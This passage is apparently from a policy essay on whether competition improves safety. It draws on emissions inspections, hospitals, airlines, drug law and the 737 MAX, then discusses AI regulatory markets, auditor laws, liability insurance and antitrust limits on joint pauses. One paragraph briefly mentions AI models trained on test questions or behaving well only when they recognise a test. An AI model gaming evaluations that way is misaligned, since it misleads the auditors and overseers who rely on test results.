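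A mechanic can cheat on an inspection by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before the computer has repeated all its checks. Inspectors could accept two unfinished checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so cheating was harder on those. Each additional rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.254 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Making the test harder to fake removed nearly all the damage from competition, even though garages still had the same reasons to cheat.

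Each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established station. But new stations with no rivals were stricter than established ones by almost a full point, so by these figures they became more lenient only when they had at least five rivals nearby.

All this happened under a binding rule. In 2010 the state inspected stations nearly 7,000 times, many of them undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences. A stricter rule did not necessarily help either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state lowered its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing immediately passed.

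Credit ratings seem to follow the same pattern. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which a third rating agency's entry pushed ratings up. Companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings and want high ones, while investors bear the losses if the ratings are wrong.

### Hospitals with fixed prices

English hospitals also compete at prices fixed by the government, but with the opposite result. From January 2006, patients who needed a planned operation could choose between hospitals. The government paid hospitals for each procedure, so a hospital that lost patients lost money. It also published waiting times and, later, death rates.

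Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, followed 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Before the reform, the share who died within 30 days fell at about the same speed everywhere. Afterwards it fell faster in places where patients had more hospitals within reach. To measure competition, the study takes the negative logarithm of the usual concentration index, the sum of squared market shares:

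competition = −ln(sum of squared shares)

With two equal hospitals, the sum is 0.5 and the index is 0.69. With four, the sum is 0.25 and the index is 1.39. After the reform, the death rate fell by an additional 0.14 percentage points a quarter for each extra point on the index. With four hospitals instead of two, it therefore fell faster by 0.69 × 0.14 × 4, or about 0.39 points a year. This is a large effect, since the national rate fell by only about 0.6 points a year, from 15.6% in 2002 to 12.0% in 2008. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart attack deaths a year.

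It is odd that competition would affect deaths from heart attacks, because an ambulance usually takes patients to the nearest hospital, not one they choose. Cooper and colleagues used these deaths as a measure because hospitals can hardly manipulate them, and suggest that competing for planned operations made hospitals better managed in general. Allyson Pollock and other critics objected in the *Lancet* in 2011 that this link was implausible. Their doubt is reasonable, because something else might have improved emergency care in cities, where hospitals are close together. But Cooper and colleagues found no similar effect when they replaced competition between hospitals with competition between local schools, which is also stronger in cities.

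More direct evidence also comes from patients who did choose a hospital. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* describes research which found that heart-bypass patients paid more attention to hospitals' quality after the reform, and that death rates fell.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, studied the same reform using 162 hospitals and found a similar result. When the concentration of a hospital's market fell by 10%, its heart-attack death rate fell by about 2.5%, or a third of a percentage point. Deaths from other causes also fell, but by less. Patients went home sooner, and hospitals spent no more. Better hospitals gained more patients than worse ones, as expected if patients were responding to quality. The same comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, showed no effect.

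### Hospitals that competed on price

England had tried competition between hospitals before. From 1991, local health authorities bought care in bulk and bargained with hospitals over price, but had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that heart-attack death rates were slightly higher where hospitals faced more competition. They could compare several periods because the government promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997.

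Competition did reduce waiting times, which were easy for the authorities to see. Hospitals under pressure seem to have moved staff and money away from things their buyers could not measure and towards things the buyers could. Carol Propper worked on both this study and one of the studies of the 2006 reform, so differences in the researchers' views probably do not explain the opposite results.

It is harder to say which part of the 2006 reform made the difference, because the government fixed prices, published more about quality and let patients choose, all within a few years. Any one of these changes might have been enough, or all three might have been necessary.

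Fixing prices can also fail if the price is too low. A hospital that receives £4,000 for an operation costing £5,000 loses £1,000 on every patient it attracts, so it has no reason to build a reputation for quality. One American study that Cooper and colleagues review found more deaths where hospitals in California faced more competition. Its explanation was that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid hospitals too little for treating heart attacks.

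### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 the American government controlled airlines' fares and routes. Airlines could not undercut each other, so they competed on service. According to Gaynor and colleagues, some of the theory behind fixed-price competition between hospitals comes from studies of this period. The Airline Deregulation Act then removed these controls, and many people feared that airlines in a price war would spend less on maintenance and training.

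Airline accident rates continued to fall in the following decade, which counts against the idea that competing on price must make an industry more dangerous. Accidents might have fallen even faster without price competition, though, because aircraft and air traffic control were also improving.

Nancy Rose found a reason for some of the original worry in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), which compared the profits and safety records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones, tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents afterwards. They may have saved money on safety, but poor management might also cause both low profits and accidents. If saving money on safety is part of the reason, competition may be most dangerous when it leaves a company short of money. An AI developer with large computing contracts could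 get into this position if its revenue stopped growing.

Passengers have strong reasons to avoid an unsafe airline, and crashes are widely reported, but crashes are too rare for most passengers to compare airlines on safety. After the US deregulated air fares in 1978, the Federal Aviation Administration still inspected airlines and enforced safety rules, so no airline could legally cut its fares by dropping required maintenance. The good safety record afterwards is therefore evidence about price competition combined with safety regulation.

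### What a drug law cost

The American drug industry provides better evidence about the drawbacks of regulation than about competition. From 1938, manufacturers had to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required them to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it.

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman accepted that the 1962 drug law kept some useless drugs off the market, but calculated that patients lost much more by missing out on good ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all American spending on medicines.

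Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easiest discoveries. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later compared the United States with Britain, where research productivity had also fallen, but not as much. The law probably explains only some of the American decline.

Peltzman also assumed that doctors would soon notice if a drug did not work and stop prescribing it. He found little sign in the sales figures that this had happened, and concluded that few of the older drugs had been useless. But doctors may find it very hard to tell whether a drug works. If 70% of patients recover from an illness without treatment, a doctor who gives them a worthless pill will see seven in ten get better and may credit the pill. When the FDA, the American drug regulator, reviewed medicines approved before 1962, it found roughly 1,000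 of about 3,400 ineffective. Companies had been competing to sell these drugs to people who had strong reasons to care whether they worked.

The law therefore provided information that the market had not, but it also delayed or prevented some useful drugs. A regulator has to weigh the information against the lost or delayed drugs, and the explanation being tested here gives no basis for deciding how strict the rule should be.

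### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Homeland Security Newswire's commentary *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* treats the MAX as a clear case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure.

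The official findings partly support this. In September 2020 the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had been under great pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, a more fuel-efficient rival that was selling very well. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was needed. Telling regulators and pilots more about MCAS would have made simulator training more likely.

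The law required the FAA to approve the aircraft, but the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. It relied on them to tell it what mattered, even though Boeing had a commercial motive to say little. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also heard of undue pressure on some of the Boeing engineers who did the delegated work.

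Airlines wanted leniency over training, much as drivers want it over emissions, but no airline wanted an aircraft that might crash, since a crash would lose it customers and perhaps the aircraft. Airlines asked for something cheaper without knowing how dangerous it was, and their passengers bore most of the harm. The case also weakens Amodei's comparison of AI models to aircraft, which he used to argue for approval before release, because a legal power to block a product achieves little if the regulator depends on the manufacturer to understand it.

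### How well the explanation fits

| Case | Could buyers judge safety? | Who bore the harm | Did sellers compete on price? | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Not relevant, since buyers wanted a pass | Mostly the public | No | More rivals, more false passes | Good, except on price |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly, from published data and their doctors | Patients | No | Fewer deaths | Good |
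| English hospitals in the 1990s | Hardly | Patients, though health authorities paid | Yes | More deaths, shorter waits | Good |
| Airlines after 1978 | Only roughly | Mostly passengers | Yes | Accidents kept falling under FAA rules | Poor on price |
| Medicines before 1962 | Often not | Patients | Sometimes | Many ineffective drugs on sale | Good on measurement only |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No, because Boeing withheld information | Mostly passengers | Yes, including training costs | Two crashes | Good |

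Price is the weakest part of the explanation. Garages competed at fixed prices and became more lenient, while airlines competed on price and kept getting safer. When prices are fixed, sellers compete harder on whatever else buyers want. Hospital patients wanted to survive, but drivers wanted a certificate, which they were more likely to get from a lenient garage.

The cases support the other two parts better. Competition did good where sellers offered what buyers wanted and buyers could recognise good quality. Buyers of hospital care in the 1990s and buyers of medicines wanted quality but could not see it, so sellers had more to gain from shorter waits or better marketing. Six cases, chosen partly because they are well known, cannot prove such a rule. They also differ in many ways that the table leaves out.

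Evidence on workplace injuries suggests that competition can improve safety even when the people harmed are not the buyers. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes research in which companies under more competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Injured workers can leave, and an accident can stop production, so the employer shares some of the loss. Competition seems to improve safety when the people at risk can make a careless company lose money, as workers and patients often can but people breathing exhaust fumes cannot.

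### Where AI would fall

In some areas of product safety, AI companies compete in a similar way to English hospitals after 2006. Businesses want agents that do not cheat, and they can now compare agents on this. Competition over honesty could help people who never chose the product, much as heart-attack patients may have gained from competition over hip operations. But AI prices are not fixed as the hospitals' prices were, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete on price. So developers may be tempted, as hospitals were in the 1990s, to improve what customers notice first, such as speed and coding scores.

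Flattery is more like the ineffective medicines, because users feel better and cannot easily tell that the product did them no good. Better measurement could make it more like the hospital case, if users preferred the honest model once they saw the results.

Emissions testing is the closest parallel to AI's external risks, because in both cases some buyers want leniency and outsiders bear the harm. Competitor clauses in companies' safety policies could let a developer move towards a laxer rival's standards, as garages seem to have done. If AI followed the same pattern, adding developers would weaken safeguards even if every developer obeyed the letter of its own rules. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay would face the same temptation to be lenient as the garages.

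The New York results are also somewhat encouraging, because competition made almost no difference for cars whose test was harder to fake. An equivalent test for AI would be one that a developer cannot pass by training its model on the questions, or by producing a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

None of these industries risked a single accident that nobody could reverse. Economists could compare 28 million emissions tests and hundreds of thousands of heart attacks because each harm was small compared with the whole, and most people survived and could learn from it. Even the MAX crashes killed hundreds of people rather than millions, and authorities around the world grounded the plane after the second one. The FAA let it carry passengers again only in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

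The averages in these studies are therefore a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A rise of 0.089 points in false passes is tolerable when each one means a dirtier car, but a similar rise in the chance of losing control of AI might not be. Peltzman could compare lives lost to delay with lives saved by caution because both were common enough to estimate. A regulator deciding how long to delay an AI model would have to make the same comparison with no record of past catastrophes, and the first one might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

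## Proposals that combine competition with rules

English hospitals competed on quality after 2006 partly because the government had fixed their prices and published some of their results. Under some proposals for AI, the government would also design a market. It would set the result it wants, and private companies would compete to deliver it.

### Regulators that compete for clients

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI. A government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators could have the power to demand audits, impose fines and revoke a company's licence. A regulator that invented a faster or more reliable test could win clients from its competitors, so regulators would have a reason to keep up with the technology.

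The danger is that AI companies would hire the most lenient regulator, much as New York's drivers benefited from lenient garages. The government would therefore have to check the regulators' work and withdraw licences from those that missed too many problems. It would still need expert officials, though probably fewer than if it examined every model itself.

### Why a bounty fails

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, argue that governments should pay regulators even when those regulators catch no unsafe companies. They use game theory to show that paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies would fail.

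In this model, a regulator can spend 1 on good testing, which catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch none. AI companies see what the regulator has done before they decide how careful to be. The government has 1.2 to spend per company. It can offer this as a bounty, or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator can expect to earn.

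| AI companies are careful | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, no testing | Refundable payment, good testing | Refundable payment, no testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Only if testing is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If companies are never careful, a regulator that tests well under a bounty loses 0.28 on average (0.6 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.28). With the refundable payment, the regulator keeps its money only if it catches both of two rival companies, which has a 36% chance (0.6²).

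Companies that watch their regulator will behave as in the last row. Under a bounty, a regulator with good tests scares them into being careful, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent. It then stops testing, and they become careless again. A bigger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 2, good testing would earn the regulator 0.2 if companies were never careful, but it would still lose 1 as soon as they responded to the tests. The refundable payment rewards the regulator for deterring carelessness, and it works as long as it exceeds the cost of good testing.

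Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that copied whichever of their peers did best. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With refundable payments, many regulators invested and companies became safer. Some regulators still grew complacent, because a regulator earns more by not testing when companies are careful out of habit (first row of the table), and companies can then become careless again without the regulator noticing.

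### When companies need a regulator

In the model, some AI companies would be careful even without regulation, and others take risks that are worth taking. To find where regulation helps, let s be how many times faster a careless company develops AI than a careful one, and let p be the chance that the careless company avoids a disaster. The prize is 1, and the cost of safety measures is negligible.

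Two careful companies get 0.5 each. Two careless ones get 0.5ps each, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. So if ps is below 1, the companies do better when both are careful. But a careful company facing a careless one gets nothing, while the careless one gets ps. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless expects 0.25 from being careful and 0.75ps from being careless, so it will be careful only if ps is below 1/3.

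Companies therefore race against their own joint interest when the risk of disaster, 1 − p, is between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, this "dilemma zone" covers risks of about 33% to 78%. Bova and colleagues describe it as the range where society wants safety and companies don't provide it, but they measure society's interest only by the companies' combined payoffs. Counting harm to outsiders would widen the zone, because care would be worthwhile at lower risks too.

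Regulators can also be too strict in this model. Bova and colleagues find that catching about 60% of unsafe companies works best, because a much higher rate would slow development even where the risk was low enough to accept. They conclude that, when nobody knows the size of the risk, a regulatory market strikes a much better balance between being too strict and too lenient than direct government regulation of AI companies does.

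The refundable payment depends on the government finding out what regulators missed. If the government discovers only one miss in four, a regulator that does no testing usually keeps its money, and the payment has to exceed 4 instead of 1 to make good testing worthwhile. A refund after a catastrophe would come too late. The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, so it doesn't account for companies seeking a lenient regulator.

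### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create part of a regulatory market. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

From 2029, California's AB 1405 will require everyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who was in charge of the audited work at the client within the past 12 months.

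The other law, SB 813, lets a state agency approve auditors, called independent verification organisations, that have proven expertise in AI risks. The agency will set procedures for withdrawing approval, for example over a conflict of interest. The company under review may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

California has therefore arranged a supply of auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The two laws set no safety target, and they don't let auditors fine a company or stop a model. Audits under these laws check whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, an auditor may confirm that a company follows weak rules it wrote itself.

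Developers benefit from an audit mainly in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier draft of the law, private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the easiest certifier, and the final law weakens both incentives.

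The ban on fees that depend on the result alone will not prevent leniency. New York's garages charged the same fee whether a car passed or failed, but they still wanted the driver to come back. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. When auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. California could adopt all three measures, but it would first have to make audits compulsory.

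Newsom seems to want stronger rules. On 18 September he ordered the agency to publish its criteria for approved auditors by May 2027, about eight months early. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing these auditors inside frontier developers and on extending compulsory incident reports to any loss of control. Extending the reports would settle whether a developer has to report an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

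### An industry that regulates itself under supervision

Brookings suggests two existing bodies as models for regulating AI. One is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerages' own regulator, which applies a code developed by the industry and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-led body that sets standards to prevent blackouts. Brookings also wants the market to reward companies that do more than the minimum.

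Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an AI version might work. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Technical staff on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules. The body could require expert red teaming before every release. Industry funding would let it pay market wages, which government offices usually cannot. A company that delayed a launch to meet the rules would lose less business, since its competitors would have to meet them too.

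Mark accepts that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. This is a fair point about secrecy, but it doesn't address the small number of frontier developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single brokerage can expect to shape its rules. At an AI body, a handful of companies would write rules for their closest rivals. They might agree on weak standards, or set standards that suited them and kept out newcomers.

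Independent directors could outvote them, but would depend on the developers' staff to explain what was technically possible. The Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing in the same way. The supervising agency would therefore need its own experts and the power to impose a rule the industry had rejected.

### Liability with compulsory insurance

Liability also lets the developer decide which precautions are worth their cost. This works badly if the developer cannot pay for the damage it might do, a problem that compulsory insurance is meant to solve.

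Suppose a start-up worth $50 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the most the start-up can lose is $50 million, so the precaution saves it only $250,000 a year on average and isn't worth buying. If the law requires full insurance, a fair premium is $10 million a year, or $5 million with the precaution. The start-up will then buy the precaution, provided the insurer can tell that it works.

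Insurers would compete on price, so one that judged AI risks better could offer careful developers a lower premium. But an insurer that charged too little for catastrophic risk would also win clients, and could make money for years before a disaster happened. A government would have to ensure that insurers held enough capital and priced the risk sensibly, so it would still need to understand the risk.

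No insurer could pay for a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A law requiring developers to insure against one would amount to a ban if nobody sold the coverage. If the law required less coverage, developers would again have little financial reason to prevent damage above the limit.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators share the extra cost. The insurance and shared payments together provide about $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. A similar arrangement might be useful among a few AI developers. But the act caps the industry's liability, so the public could bear much of the cost of an accident that exceeded the cap.

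The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through extra damages in cases where the harm could have been much worse. Suppose a break-in cost its victim $1 million but had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add $100 million, which is the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. A judge would struggle to estimate that probability. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, or $9 million here, so legislators might have to create a new kind of penalty.

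### A public project

A government could also enter the race by funding an AI project with instructions to put safety before speed and publish methods that private companies could copy. The staff would not depend on sales, so they could accept delays. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race to AGI, such a project also makes private developers more cautious. The University of Chicago reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar.

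To reduce the risk of disaster, a public project probably has to be good enough to win the race. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, two private teams ran a 50% risk. Adding an equally talented public team that takes every precaution leaves the risk about the same, because it is so slow that it wins fewer than 4% of races. If the public team replaced one of the private teams, the risk would fall to about 12%, as it did when one team promised complete safety.

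Keeping up would be very expensive, given what Anthropic alone has promised to spend on computing. Politicians who had spent that much might also lose patience with a project that was always behind, or tell it to hurry if China seemed close. A cheaper project could limit itself to safety research and share the results, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model would still help companies hold back.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

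Rivals could also agree among themselves to slow down, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning the court will not consider any justification.

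Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement among competitors to limit output, because the companies would be promising not to develop or release products. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. An association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

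Felstead applies this to a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model failed, its developer would pause, the others would pause work on similar models, and all would resume once they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause. It is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. It is highest if the companies sign an agreement with each other.

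For a pause to work, companies need firm commitments, a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating, but a prosecutor could use all of these as evidence of an illegal agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even an unenforceable public agreement can move companies from racing to pacing when the danger is moderate, but competition law may deter them from making one.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November raised no such problem because the company acted alone.

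### What rivals may do together

Much other cooperation on safety carries less antitrust risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint red teaming, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work and common technical standards. None of these requires a company to hold back a product. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

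Uncertainty about antitrust law may still discourage deeper cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing an analysis in Lawfare, suggests that antitrust concerns may prevent such tests on unreleased systems, where they could do the most good.

Lawyers disagree about how to treat agreements to slow AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court would see a promise to slow development together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a campaign group, similarly thinks AI companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of developing safety procedures together. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice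 Department's antitrust division, is less worried, arguing that an agreement to prevent catastrophe ultimately increases output and that the law protects restrictions needed for a legitimate joint effort. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both men's views.

Bergmayer's advice might help the companies in court, but it would weaken the agreement, because no company can count on the others to wait if each keeps its own timetable.

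### Guidance, exemptions and laws

In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Agreements on when to release products are much harder to defend than conversations about safety.

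Antitrust officials of both parties were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. Lina Khan, who held the job under President Biden, said existing laws applied to AI as to everything else. Her former colleague Jonathan Kanter said genuine cooperation on safety was already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

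These officials reassure companies that want to share information about weaknesses and attacks, but their reassurance does not settle whether companies can legally agree on the pace of development. The government's 2014 statement on cyberthreats does not settle it either. New guidance could cover pacing, and the Justice Department was considering some, but guidance mainly describes what federal officials will do. State attorneys general and private parties could still sue, and private parties can win three times their losses.

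Ordinary safe harbours are hard to apply to frontier developers, as one proposal for guidance shows. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a threshold of 25% of the market for joint research. OpenAI alone has about 60% of the consumer market, so by that measure any project it joined would exceed the threshold.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach certain dangerous capabilities, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. For the same reason, a supervised industry body is better than a private pact, if Congress gives an agency the power to approve the body's rules.

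### When a safety pact becomes a cartel

A joint slowdown could be profitable for developers even if AI posed no danger. Developers spend huge sums on training because their rivals do. If they all delayed their next models by six months, they could postpone much of that spending and would have less reason to cut the prices of their current models. Customers would pay more as a result, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether the companies had agreed to the delay because they feared the technology or because they wanted the profit.

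The companies in a pact could also use its safety standards against outsiders. AI Central points out that a company that helps set the threshold for releasing a model can influence when a competitor's model passes. Its main example is Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic formed to look for security holes in critical infrastructure. Members got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which other companies could not buy. Restricting a dangerous hacking tool is sensible, but the restriction also gave members an advantage over their competitors.

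An agreement between competitors can even reduce safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust better than the law required, after they had worked together on the technology. AI developers who agreed on common safeguards might likewise agree, openly or not, that nobody would exceed them. Competition law could preserve competition on safety by prohibiting such agreements. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns that an agreement not to deploy safety measures could be illegal.

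Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow one, with conditions that keep companies from using it to collude. Congress could, for example, limit the exemption to pauses triggered by a specific test result, have an outsider decide when they end, ban any discussion of prices, and let newcomers join on equal terms. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which could still treat an agreement to pause as a cartel.
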